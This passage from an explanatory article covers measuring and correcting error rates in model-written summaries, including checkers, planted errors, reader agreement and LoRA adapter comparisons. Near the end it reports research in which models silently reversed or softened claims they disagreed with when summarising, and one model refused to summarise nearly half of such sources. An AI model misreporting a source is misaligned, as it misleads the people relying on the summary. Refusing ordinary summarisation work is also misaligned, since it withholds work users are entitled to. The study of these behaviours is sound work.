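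The same study shows how much a threshold depends on the set-up. AlignScore gave the unaltered legal summaries an average of 0.36 when it compared each sentence with single source sentences, and 0.64 when the comparison also included the two sentences on either side. With a threshold of 0.5, the average summary would fail in the first set-up and pass in the second. A developer who changes the length of the source passages therefore has to measure the catch and false-flag rates again.

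Liu and colleagues tested for both missed errors and false alarms. They introduced errors into correct answers to questions about a passage by changing a number, replacing a name or flipping a negation, and used faithful paraphrases as a control. Their metric, CHORD, runs a language model on the passage and answer together, and compares the model's internal activations for the tested answers with those for a reference set of correct answers. The scores below are in standard deviations of the difference that arises by chance between two sets of correct text.

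| Model used for the comparison | Wrong number | Wrong name | Flipped negation | Faithful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B (CHORD) | 258.7 | 112.0 | 380.5 | −0.4 |
| GPT-2-large | 4.9 | 1.0 | 5.6 | 0.7 |

With GPT-2, CHORD scores a set of answers with wrong names almost the same as a set of correct paraphrases. With the larger model, it clearly separates all three kinds of error from correct paraphrases, though wrong names still give the weakest signal. But CHORD compares whole sets of texts, so it can't identify which answer in a set is wrong, and its scores don't measure the share of errors a checker would catch.

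In the paper's main experiment, one version of MAUVE, an established metric for comparing sets of texts, gave nearly the same score to passages with planted contradictions (27.6) as to harmless paraphrases (27.3). Without the paraphrases as a control, the 27.6 would look like a clear detection.

Planting changes in the source tests the summariser instead of the checker. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) replaced terms in radiology reports using a list of 247 terms that a radiologist had validated. They then had six models explain the original and altered reports for patients. In one example, "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall became "severe", and "no evidence of" inflammation became "cannot exclude". A faithful summary of the altered report should include both changes.

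GPT-5-mini, the best of the six, missed the following shares of the changes.

| Kind of term | Missed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 248 | 1,048 | 23.7% |
| Certainty | 85 | 382 | 22.3% |
| Descriptors, such as "substantial" | 331 | 1,558 | 21.2% |
| Pathology | 102 | 1,256 | 8.1% |

The model was much better at keeping the name of the disease than its location, severity or likelihood. It did worst on the word "suspicious", where it missed 24 of 46 changes.

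These rates are probably too high. GPT-5 listed the differences between the summaries of the original and altered reports, and a program searched the list for the substituted terms, allowing only for plurals and similar variants. If the summary turned "substantial" into "large", as a good lay summary might, the program could count a miss. GPT-5 could also overlook a difference. The method is still useful to anyone training a summariser, because it can reveal a model that writes what reports usually contain instead of what the report in front of it contains.

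### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

A checker that catches planted errors may still miss those a model makes on its own. Belikova and Rykov (2026) warn in *Mycelium*, a survey of tests for detecting unsupported text, that results on artificial errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones, because artificial errors reflect the procedure that produced them.

Checkers can score much higher on planted errors than on real ones. In *DetailVerifyBench* (2026), models had to mark the wrong words in long image captions. Gemini 3 Pro had an F1 of 0.64 on planted errors and 0.10 on real ones, and GPT-5.4 had 0.45 and 0.07. The paper attributes the gap to planted errors being local changes to clean text, while real errors are connected to how the model wrote the rest. The gap may differ in size for summaries, because checking captions against images is a different task. The models ranked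 nearly the same on both kinds of error, which suggests that planted errors can identify the better of two checkers even when they exaggerate how good both are.

*The Semantic Illusion* (2025) reports an even larger difference for detectors that compare embeddings. They wrongly flagged none of the sound answers when the errors were answers swapped in from other questions, but flagged every sound answer on HaluEval, a test set whose errors the paper describes as real. Belikova and Rykov class HaluEval as synthetic because its makers deliberately generated the wrong answers and then filtered them. If that is right, the comparison is between crude and subtle planted errors, and the difficulty of a planted test depends heavily on how carefully its makers write the errors.

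The best planted errors are therefore copies of the system's own mistakes. When a reviewer finds that the summariser has credited a lawyer's argument to a court, the developer can plant the same mistake in twenty other summaries. The developer can also provoke genuine errors. Belikova and Rykov describe a test set that withholds the text needed to answer a question, so that the model has to guess. For a summariser, the developer could cut off the end of the source and check the summary against the full text, though the resulting errors are mostly unsupported additions.

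Collecting naturally occurring errors is slow. For *HalluPeer* (2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews with the research papers under review and found false claims about the paper in 20 reviews (1.7%). At that rate, they would have to read about 5,800 reviews to find 100 with false claims.

### From the flag rate to the error rate

Let π be the true share of faulty outputs, c the catch rate and f the false-flag rate. The share of outputs that the checker flags, q, is made up of real faults and false alarms:

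q = cπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives

π = (q − f) / (c − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which statisticians have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for language models used as judges.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a checker catches 70% of faulty outputs, wrongly flags 5% of sound ones and flags 10% of all outputs. The true rate of faulty outputs is then (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 7.7%. The numbers for 1,000 outputs would be as follows.

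| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Sound | 46 | 877 | 923 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Nearly half the flags are false alarms, and about one in 39 of the outputs that pass is faulty.

Small changes in the two measured rates greatly affect the result. Every row below assumes the checker flags 10% of outputs.

| Catch rate | False-flag rate | Implied true rate |
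|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5% | 7.7% |
| 50% | 5% | 11.1% |
| 30% | 5% | 20.0% |
| 70% | 2% | 11.8% |
| 70% | 8% | 3.2% |

If planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the developer will underestimate the rate. For example, if the checker caught 70% of planted errors but only 30% of real ones, the developer would calculate a rate of 7.7% (first row) when the true rate was 20.0% (third row).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the uncertainty of the corrected rate. In the notation used here, its variance is approximately

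[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² c(1 − c)/m₁] / (c − f)²

where n is the number of outputs the checker has judged, m₀ the number of sound texts used to measure f, and m₁ the number of faulty texts used to measure c. With 1,000 outputs, 200 sound texts and 100 faulty ones, the 95% interval for the example runs from about 2% to 13%. About two thirds of the variance comes from the false-flag rate, because sound outputs are so common that a small error in f changes the count of false alarms a great deal. Extra labelling effort should therefore mostly go into confirming more sound texts.

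The developer could also estimate the share of faulty outputs without the checker. Somebody already has to read the 200 sound texts to confirm that they are sound. If that person instead read 200 outputs chosen at random and counted the faulty ones, the margin of error would be about 3.7 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the corrected flag rate. Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. At this level of accuracy, a checker is more useful for finding errors to fix than for counting them.

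### When the correction goes wrong

The correction works even if half the test texts have planted errors and only a few real outputs have errors, because c and f are measured separately on faulty and sound texts. But it assumes that the checker flags faulty outputs at the same rate in use as in the test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this assumption can fail when a developer measures the rates on one model's outputs and applies them to another's.

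Suppose that the adapted and unadapted models each produce faulty outputs 8% of the time, and that the checker's false-flag rate is 5% for both. The checker catches 70% of the adapted model's faults but only 50% of the unadapted model's, perhaps because the unadapted model writes longer sentences. It flags 10.2% of the adapted model's outputs and 8.6% of the unadapted model's. Assuming a 70% catch rate for both gives estimated fault rates of 8.0% and 5.5%, so the adapter appears to increase faults even though the true rates are equal.

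Fiedler found larger differences in practice. The quantity c − f measures how well a checker tells faulty outputs from sound ones, and it is 0.65 in the example. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, it was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, using the same rates for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. To compare two models, a developer needs a separate set of human-checked outputs from each.

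The formula can also return a negative number, when the checker flags fewer outputs than expected from its false-flag rate alone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to count similar comments by different reviewers, replaced negative results with zero. That is reasonable as long as the confidence interval is reported too, because a zero here doesn't prove there are no errors. The study computed its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because comments on the same paper are related. Summaries of the same source are related too, so they should also be resampled together.

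A developer can measure the catch rate on real errors by having people read some of the outputs that the checker passed. Suppose the checker flags 1,000 of 10,000 outputs. Reviewers read 100 of the flagged outputs and find 54 faulty, then read 300 of the 9,000 it passed and find 8 faulty. That implies about 540 faulty outputs among the flagged and 240 among the others, so the checker caught roughly 69% of the faults. With only 8 errors found in the second group, the catch rate could be anywhere from about 54% to 82%. The objection to planted errors doesn't apply here, because this method uses none.

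### When nobody finds an error

If reviewers read 300 randomly chosen outputs and find no serious errors, the 95% upper limit on the true rate of serious errors is still about 1%. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. It is close to 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

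| Serious errors found in 300 outputs | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |

If a hospital produces 10,000 summaries a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 serious errors, so a sample of 300 with no serious errors may not be reassuring enough. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs without a serious error. The limit applies only to the kind of document in the sample. If 20 of the 300 were court judgments, the upper limit for judgments alone is about 14%.

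The rule assumes that the reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only 80%, the limit for 300 outputs rises to 1.25%.

The same reasoning is weaker when a checker finds nothing. According to *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of model judges monitoring automated transactions, a judge's report of 0% puts no limit on the true error rate without independent human data. If the checker were reliably known to catch 70% of errors, zero flags in 1,000 outputs would imply a true error rate of at most about 0.4%. But that catch rate has to come from human-checked examples, and if the checker cannot detect one type of error, such as a lawyer's argument presented as a ruling, the absence of flags is no evidence about how often that type occurs.

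### Who should read, and what they should see

Any careful reader can check whether a number or a side of the body matches the source. Judging whether "cannot exclude" and "no evidence of" mean different things to a patient takes medical training, and telling a court's holding from a passing remark takes a lawyer who knows that court system. The readers also need practice with the instructions, ideally on a few outputs they discuss together and then leave out of the results.

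*Clinical Summaries of Social Media Timelines for Mental Health Monitoring* (Klein, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that others could copy. Three trained graduate students in clinical psychology read each person's full series of posts, then rated three summaries by models and one by a fellow student without knowing who or what had written them. On a 1-to-5 scale for factual consistency, the human summaries averaged 3.75, and two of the model systems averaged 3.35 and 3.08.

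Even summaries written by trained people scored only 3.75 with these raters. Without that comparison, a reader might have taken 3.35 as a sign of serious trouble. One weakness is that the raters had all written summaries for the study, so they may have recognised a colleague's style.

Readers should see the exact text the model received, the list of essential claims and a description of the intended audience. They shouldn't see the model's name or the checker's verdict, since a reader who knows the checker passed a summary may read it less carefully. It's best not to show them the reference summary either, because it can contain facts that weren't in the model's input.

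Planted errors can also test the readers. If a developer mixes 20 altered summaries into a pile of 300 and a reader notices 16, that reader's catch rate is about 80%. The final count must exclude the altered summaries.

### How far expert readers agree

A result from one reader may depend on that reader's habits. *Faithful by Design* used a single annotator to score 51 pairs of clinical-trial texts from 1 to 3, so there is no way to tell from the study whether another annotator would have scored them differently.

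Paschali and colleagues had two radiologists in training independently rate 105 cases, each with summaries of the original and altered reports. They measured agreement by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible label.

| Question | The two radiologists | GPT-5 and each radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Are the unaltered facts preserved? | 0.54 | 0.52 and 0.59 |
| Is the certainty preserved? | 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.52 |
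| Is anything made up? | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.52 |
| Does the summary reflect the edits? | 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.59 |

GPT-5 agreed with the radiologists about as well as they agreed with each other, as the paper concludes, but that level of agreement is very low. The top three questions have yes-or-no answers, and two readers who answered at random, with "yes" equally common for both, would have an average agreement of 0.50. With a standard error of about 0.05, the radiologists' agreement on these questions can't be distinguished from chance, so matching it is weak evidence that GPT-5 is a good judge.

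The last question had three possible grades, so random answers would give an average agreement of only about 0.33. The readers agreed more than chance would explain. They had a list of the altered terms and knew what to look for, which is a good argument for asking readers about specific claims instead of whole summaries.

Radiologists disagree partly because they have different ideas of what counts as an error. Among 100 made-up statements in these summaries, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report didn't contain, and only two were about invented diseases. One radiologist may regard "talk to your doctor about these results" as harmless and another as an addition, so the instructions should specify whether to count such statements as errors.

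No single measure of agreement works well when errors are rare. Suppose two readers label 1,000 claims and each marks 50 as wrong, but only 10 claims are in both sets. The readers agree on 92% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 0.16. Their macro-F1 is 0.58, higher than most of the radiologists' figures. Reporting that both readers marked 10 of the 90 claims that at least one of them marked is simpler and more informative than any of these measures.

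The gap between raw agreement and kappa is common. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with a clinician on 80% of questions about the contents of 50 hospital discharge summaries, but kappa was only 0.50. Paschali and colleagues avoided kappa because it becomes unstable when one label is much more common than the others. Reporting the full table of both readers' labels lets others calculate whichever measure they prefer.

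Published figures seem to be lacking on how well experts agree when they judge legal summaries, so legal teams have to measure this themselves. The radiology results suggest they shouldn't expect high agreement without training the reviewers.

A second model is a cheaper alternative to a second reader. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization* (2026), a model that couldn't see the checker's labels agreed with 88% of them on whether the patient's records supported a fact. The paper treats this as a supplement to clinician review, and two models can easily make the same mistakes.

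Having two independent readers also makes it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors and the other 18, with 12 in common. The second reader found 12 of the first reader's 20, or 60%. If the second reader's 18 are also 60% of all the errors, there are 30 in total. The two readers found 26 between them, so both missed 4. The real number missed is probably higher, since an error that is hard for one reader to notice is usually hard for the other. Where the two disagree about a claim, a third expert should decide, but the original labels should stay on record.

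### Choosing which outputs to read

Reviewers' time is best spent on sources where errors are likely, such as those with negations, several numbers, more than one speaker or a sequence of events. When clinicians reviewed summaries by Zeba and colleagues' LoRA model, the few problems they found mostly involved rare illnesses and the timing of events over long periods.

The developer can divide the outputs into a risky group and a plain one and read a random sample from each, taking a larger share of the risky group. The overall error rate is then the average of the two groups' error rates, weighted by group size. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 outputs are risky, and reviewers find 12 errors in 200 of these and one error in 100 of the others. Dividing 13 errors by 300 outputs gives 4.3%, which is too high because risky outputs are overrepresented in the sample. The correct estimate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8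 × 1%, or 2.0%.

Most of the uncertainty in that 2.0% comes from the plain group, where each error reviewers find stands for about 80 in the full set. Reading more of the plain outputs would make the estimate of the overall rate more accurate, but reviewers would find more errors by spending even more of their time on the risky ones.

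## Finding out whether the adapter adds or removes errors

A careful review might find that an adapted model gets 8% of its summaries wrong. Without the adapter, the model might have got 4% wrong, or 15%, so a reviewer can't tell from the 8% alone whether the adapter added or removed errors. LoRA makes it easy to measure the error rate without the adapter, because a developer can switch the adapter off and leave everything else in place. Published studies often omit this comparison. Shernazarov and colleagues, for example, reported no scores for the models before fine-tuning.

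### One system, run three ways

The developer runs the same sources through the unadapted model, the model with its adapter, and a fully fine-tuned copy trained on the same pairs. All three should receive the same prompt, the same amount of each source and the same decoding settings, which control how a model picks each token from its probabilities. If the settings involve chance, the same model can summarize a source differently each time. The developer can either always take the most probable token, or draw several summaries per source from each model and compare the models' error rates.

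An adapter trained with QLoRA works on top of weights compressed to 4 bits, so comparing the adapted model with the original 16-bit model would mix the effects of the adapter and the compression.

The fully fine-tuned copy helps to explain a difference between the other two.

| Unadapted | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few errors | Many | Many | The training texts, or the way both methods learn from them |
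| Few errors | Many | Few | The adapter or its settings |
| Many errors | Many | Many | The sources, the prompt or the original model |
| Many errors | Few | Few | Training removed errors, with or without an adapter |

The result in the second row is the easiest to get by accident. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at classifying prompts by safety, training each version 15 times with different random seeds. Full fine-tuning scored about two percentage points higher in the first test, but the result was inconclusive. A follow-up changed only the learning rates, choosing one for each method on separate data. LoRA then scored 84.45% and full fine-tuning 84.07%, and the standard deviation between LoRA runs fell from 1.99 to 0.65 points. A developer who trains one adapter at a default learning rate could easily blame LoRA for errors caused by a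 poor learning rate.

Using the same prompt in every run isolates the effect of the trained weights, but it may understate how well the unadapted model can perform, because the adapter was trained on thousands of examples of the required style and the unadapted model has only the instructions. A fourth run, in which the unadapted model gets the best prompt the developer can write, preferably with a few worked examples, would help show whether the adapter is worth deploying. Liao and colleagues also compared LoRA with prompting.

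That run should still use the same source texts. *Abstracts or full text?* (2026) found that models prompted with three examples wrote better lay summaries of biomedical articles overall than the same models tuned with LoRA. But the prompted models read only the abstracts, while the tuned ones read whole articles. An abstract is much easier to summarise, so we can't tell whether the adapter or the longer input made the tuned models' summaries worse.

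Reviewers should see the outputs for each source in random order, without labels showing which model wrote them. If an automatic checker counts the errors, the developer has to measure the checker's mistakes separately for each model.

### Counting the documents where the outputs differ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers judge 500 pairs of summaries, one from the adapted model and one from the unadapted model.

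| | Unadapted model right | Unadapted model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model right | 455 | 7 | 462 |
| Adapted model wrong | 18 | 20 | 38 |
| Total | 473 | 27 | 500 |

The adapted model is wrong on 7.6% of documents and the unadapted model on 5.4%. In 475 cases both are right or both are wrong, and these cases don't help to tell the models apart. That leaves 25 documents. If the adapter made no difference, each of them would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test computes the chance of a split at least as uneven as 18 to 7:

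p = 2 × [C(25,18) + C(25,19) + … + C(25,25)] / 2²⁵ = 0.04

C(25,k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of 25, and the factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the other direction. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is moderate evidence that the adapter adds errors.

A test that ignored the pairing and compared 38 errors in 500 with 27 in 500 would give a p-value of about 0.16. It would treat the difficulty of the documents as random noise, even though both models were given the same documents. Pairing removes most of that noise with no extra work.

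The estimated increase is 2.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 4.2, so the adapter may have added almost no errors or nearly doubled the error rate. If the true rates were those in the table, a repeat with 500 new documents would give a p-value below 0.05 only about half the time. A result of 14 to 11 from such a test therefore doesn't show that the adapter is harmless.

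The 25 documents are also the ones most worth reading. If the 18 new errors are reversals and the 7 that disappeared were harmless additions, the adapter has done more damage than the totals show. An adapter could even add as many reversals as it removes harmless additions, which would make the summaries more dangerous without changing the error rate.

The test also covers only one adapter, from one training run. To find out whether the training recipe adds errors, the developer has to train several adapters with different seeds and see whether most of them make more errors than the unadapted model.

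### Phi Silica and the rewriting of slides

The clearest published improvement is in *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, a Microsoft paper by Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026). They trained a rank-32 adapter for Phi Silica, a small model with 3.3 billion weights designed for devices with limited memory, to rewrite short text from presentation slides. They used 93,000 training pairs, each consisting of a text box from a public slide deck and a rewrite by OpenAI's much larger GPT-5-Chat. GPT-5-Chat then graded about 1,000 new rewrites on scales from 1 to 5.

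| | Without adapter | With adapter | GPT-5-Chat's own rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic similarity | 4.75 | 4.92 | 4.94 |
| Avoiding hallucination | 4.27 | 4.76 | 4.79 |
| Tone | 4.10 | 4.52 | 4.49 |
| Novelty | 3.59 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Fluency | 4.95 | 4.97 | 4.98 |

Fluency hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit was in meaning and tone. In one of the paper's examples, the unadapted model changed "A.A." (Alcoholics Anonymous) to "Al-Anon", a separate organisation for the families of alcoholics, while the adapted model kept the right name. In another, the unadapted model narrowed "obligations" to "debts".

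The number of faulty rewrites can't be worked out from average grades alone. If every faulty rewrite got 1 for hallucination and every sound one got 5, the share of faulty rewrites fell from about 18% to 6%. If the faulty ones got 3 instead, it fell from about 37% to 12%. Both are large improvements, but someone deciding whether to release the feature would need to know whether about 6% or 12% of rewrites were still faulty.

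The bigger difficulty is that GPT-5-Chat both wrote the targets and judged the results. If it tended to change "may" to "will" when making a sentence more direct, and didn't mark this as a change of meaning when judging, the adapter would learn the habit from the targets and still score well. The high scores therefore show that Phi Silica learned to write like GPT-5-Chat, so they are evidence that it preserves meaning only to the extent that GPT-5-Chat does.

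As precautions, Tadimeti and colleagues based the grading rules on a study with human raters and hid from the judge which model had written each rewrite. In direct comparisons, the judge still preferred GPT-5-Chat's rewrites to the adapted model's in 64% of cases, down from 76% without the adapter. Corrections like the one to "A.A." don't depend on the judge's preferences. The adapter probably reduced errors, but a different judge, or people reading a few hundred of the pairs, would give a better idea of how much.

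The size of the test set also affected the results. On some smaller samples, the unadapted model won only 12% to 13% of comparisons with GPT-5-Chat, against 22% on the final set. The gains from tuning looked larger in early experiments but varied a great deal from one sample to the next.

### "Replacement, Upgrade"

One rewrite praised in the paper appears to be a serious error. The slide contained four labels, which look like a key from a parts catalogue.

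| Original | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | Swappable | Exchangeable |
| Not Interchangeable | Not Swappable | Incompatible |
| New for Old | New Old | Replacement |
| Old for New | Old for New | Upgrade |

In such a key, "New for Old" would mean that the new part can replace the old one, and "Old for New" that the old part can replace the new one. The distinction matters when a substitution works in only one direction. The adapted model's "Replacement" leaves out the direction, and "Upgrade" reverses it, because an upgrade puts a newer part in place of an older one. "Incompatible" is also wrong, because two parts can work together even if neither can replace the other.

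The slide may come from another field, but "old for new" probably doesn't describe an upgrade in any field. The unadapted model's version is clumsy, and "New Old" makes no sense, but it preserves the other three labels. Tadimeti and colleagues describe the adapted version as having "more expressive and context-appropriate vocabulary". Compared with the source, however, the adapted version has three wrong labels instead of one garbled one, and the last of the three reverses the original meaning.

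A technician could act on "Upgrade" and fit the wrong part, so this is a grade 2 error. The adapted version also reads better than the unadapted one, so a reviewer who judged the style first might well prefer it. One example can't show how often this happens among 1,000 rewrites, but very short texts may be especially prone to it because they offer little context for working out what a label means.

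### Table descriptions that match better and say less that is true

*A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (Merimi, El Marrakchi and Satouf, 2026) found little sign of such a benefit. The task was to describe a few highlighted cells of a table in one sentence. The researchers trained a rank-16 QLoRA adapter for LLaDA, a model with 8 billion weights, on 5,000 examples and tested it on 500 more. They gave the model the same prompts with and without the adapter, including between zero and ten worked examples. An entailment model then estimated the probability that the table supported each description.

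| Examples in prompt | BLEU, unadapted | BLEU, QLoRA | Entailment, unadapted | Entailment, QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.25 | 12.09 | 0.781 | 0.726 |
| 1 | 21.54 | 24.15 | 0.623 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 21.83 | 23.28 | 0.615 | 0.531 |
| 5 | 21.96 | 23.91 | 0.516 | 0.527 |
| 10 | 20.73 | 21.99 | 0.565 | 0.552 |

The adapter raised BLEU in every row but raised entailment in only one, and only slightly. In paired tests on individual descriptions, the gains in word overlap weren't statistically significant, but the drop in entailment with one example was. The average probability of a contradiction also rose with one example, from 0.013 to 0.068.

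The drop with one example is much larger than in the other rows, and it mostly disappears with three examples. It may be specific to that set-up, so the other rows are a better guide. They suggest a small loss or no change.

Merimi and colleagues also read 30 descriptions from each version, generated with three examples in the prompt. They judged 14 of the unadapted model's descriptions faithful (47%) and 8 of the adapted model's (27%). The share with one name or thing replaced by another rose from 23% to 40%. Thirty documents provide only weak evidence, as the test from the previous example shows. If the two versions differed only on the six extra errors, p would be 0.03. If just one document went the other way, making the split 7 to 1, p would be 0.07.

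The references may explain part of the result. One table listed only a year, a film called *Kids in Love* and a role called Evelyn. The reference named the actress, Alma Jodorowsky, who wasn't in the table. The unadapted model attributed the role to Maisie Williams and the adapted one to Colin Hanks. Training on references like this teaches a model to include an actor's name even when the table doesn't supply one.

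Worked examples in the prompt seem to have a similar effect. Adding a single example lowered the unadapted model's entailment from 0.781 to 0.623. This suggests that imitating the references caused at least some of the damage, and that full fine-tuning on them, which Merimi and colleagues didn't test, could have caused it too. LLaDA is also unusual in that it fills in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right, so other models may respond differently.

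### Discharge instructions with twice as many errors

Fine-tuning did more harm in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, 2026). Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights turned accounts of patients' hospital stays into instructions for going home, either with a prompt alone or after training on such instructions written by clinicians. Two clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which version had written it, and the team settled any disagreements.

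| Error | Prompt only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported condition | 8 | 15 |
| Unsupported procedure | 2 | 11 |
| Unsupported medication | 1 | 8 |
| Contradicted fact | 8 | 7 |
| All other errors | 10 | 16 |
| Total | 29 | 57 |

With fine-tuning, grades for consistency with the source fell from 4.08 to 3.03 out of 5, while fluency grades rose from 4.05 to 4.53. Almost all the new errors were unsupported additions, and contradictions did not become more common. One likely reason is that clinicians who write such instructions know things about the patient that the account of the stay leaves out.

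The paper's main text describes the training as supervised fine-tuning but doesn't specify whether it used an adapter. The result is good evidence that training on references can double the number of errors, but not about LoRA in particular.

Other studies show that the effect of fine-tuning depends heavily on the quality of the unadapted model. In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, an untuned Llama 2 with 13 billion weights produced some text unrelated to the patient. Fine-tuning raised its ROUGE-1 score on ten cancer case summaries from 0.161 to 0.352, and its example output was relevant but still inaccurate in places. Almost any training would improve a model that can't do the task. In *A Language Model for Pediatric Occupational Therapy Documentation*, by contrast, the original Llama 2 chat model could already turn rough notes into a formal record. A version trained further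 on text from the field wrote records that were too short and often misrepresented the notes.

### Thrombectomy reports with nothing to compare

Some of the most worrying error rates come from studies that didn't test an unadapted model for comparison. In *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025) trained models to condense the detailed findings in reports on mechanical thrombectomy, an operation to pull a clot out of a brain artery after a stroke, into the short conclusion that a radiologist would write. The researchers used 1,900 German reports from the Charité hospital in Berlin for training and 100 for testing.

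The study fine-tuned 4-bit models using LoRA at rank 16 on every projection layer, which is essentially QLoRA. Two radiologists examined summaries from the four models with the best automatic scores and found hallucinations in 23% to 25% of each model's summaries. The 400 summaries gave the wrong side of the body in 51 cases and the wrong vessel in 35. One summary reported a successful operation as unsuccessful. In another case, none of the models mentioned a haemorrhage during the operation, and the summaries stated that there had been no complication.

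These errors are serious, but the study doesn't show that the adapters caused them. All seven models had LoRA training, and Eminovic and colleagues didn't test any of them without it. Two had earlier training on medical text, but they then received the same LoRA training as the rest, so their results don't show how a model performs without an adapter.

The rates might be similar because the models learned the same mistakes from the same reports. Eminovic and colleagues acknowledge that some of the radiologists' conclusions were incomplete. But the task could also have produced similar rates without any training. The models were instructed to pay particular attention to the TICI score, a grade for how well blood flow has returned, and 17 of the 100 test reports didn't contain one, so a model without an adapter would also have had to guess.

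Running the original models on the same 100 reports would take little computing time, but the radiologists would have to read another 400 summaries, and the result might still be inconclusive. By the study's own calculation, a paired test would have only about a 42% to 52% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points, so it could easily miss an adapter's raising the share of faulty summaries from 14% to 24%. The study's comparisons between models used a test for independent samples, although all the models had summarised the same reports.

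### Errors that are there before the adapter

An unadapted model has already been through several rounds of training, including some that teach it to be helpful and avoid harm. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, tested whether this makes models misreport sources they disagree with. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The two documents in a pair were the same except that one made a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting one. The model's only task was to summarise. The difference in the share of faithful summaries is what they call the FaithGap:

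FaithGap = faithful share for accepted claims − faithful share for rejected claims

A model that only reported its sources would have a gap of zero. All 22 models and training stages that Zahraei and colleagues tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points, and every gap was significant by McNemar's test. In the Llama 3.1 family, the gap was 7.2 points for the model with 8 billion weights and 26.1 points for the one with 70 billion.

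Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, had the largest gap, but its main failure on safety topics was refusing to write the summary, which a reader can't miss. It refused for 46.6% of the rejected claims. Tulu 3, an open model, more often reversed the claim without warning. Its developers released copies from several stages of training, which made it possible to trace where the reversals began. The version with 70 billion weights reversed 6.2% of the rejected claims on safety topics after training on example answers, and 46.9% after a further stage that taught it to prefer some answers to others.

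These high rates come from an artificial situation, in which an official-looking report contains a false or offensive claim stated with complete confidence. On political and moral questions, where models have no firm belief, the gap was close to zero. Zahraei and colleagues also tested models on 328 real social media posts with false health claims. Given a direct prompt, the models misreported 37% to 46% of the posts, nearly always by making the claim sound weaker. Across all prompts, only two of 4,592 responses silently reversed the claim.

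A model should seldom do this when it summarizes an ordinary drug trial. It is much more likely to do it when the source is a patient who blames a vaccine for an illness, or a witness whose account contradicts accepted science. In the table of 500 documents, these errors would mostly be among the 20 that both models got wrong, unless the adapter changed this behaviour. A developer who expects such sources should include them in the test set, because uncontroversial texts can't reveal the problem.

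The prompt can also affect how faithful a model is. An explicit instruction to be faithful improved the median model by 8.8 points but made five of the fifteen models worse. One of them, Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note disagreeing with it. The instruction forbade such notes, and the model's score fell. A developer who compares a model with and without the adapter, but includes the instruction in only one of the two tests, could easily mistake the instruction's effect for the adapter's.

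### How Google scored an adapter for Gemini Nano

Google compared its summariser with and without a LoRA adapter. Chrome for Developers' *Enhancing Gemini Nano* (2025) describes the adapter, which is for Gemini Nano, the small model built into Chrome. With the adapter, the model writes four kinds of summary: headlines, lists of key points, very short summaries labelled "tldr", and teasers meant to make people read on.

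On 970 articles, the adapter cut the share of tldr summaries with a formatting error from 41.07% to 4.61%, and the share of teasers with one from 51.17% to 6.74%. A program counted these errors with fixed rules, so there is little reason to doubt the result.

The evidence about meaning is much weaker. A larger Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, graded summaries of 500 articles for coverage, factuality, format, clarity and, for most types of summary, one further quality such as being enticing. Google combined the grades into a single score and compared it with a threshold. For short tldr summaries, what Google calls the "winrate" rose from 55.76% without the adapter to 89.50% with it. These figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't be the shares each version won in head-to-head comparisons.

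Factuality is part of the score, but Google gives no separate figure for it. Many of the unadapted model's tldr summaries had formatting errors, so better formatting could account for most of the improvement. The published figures would look much the same if the adapter had slightly increased the number of false statements.

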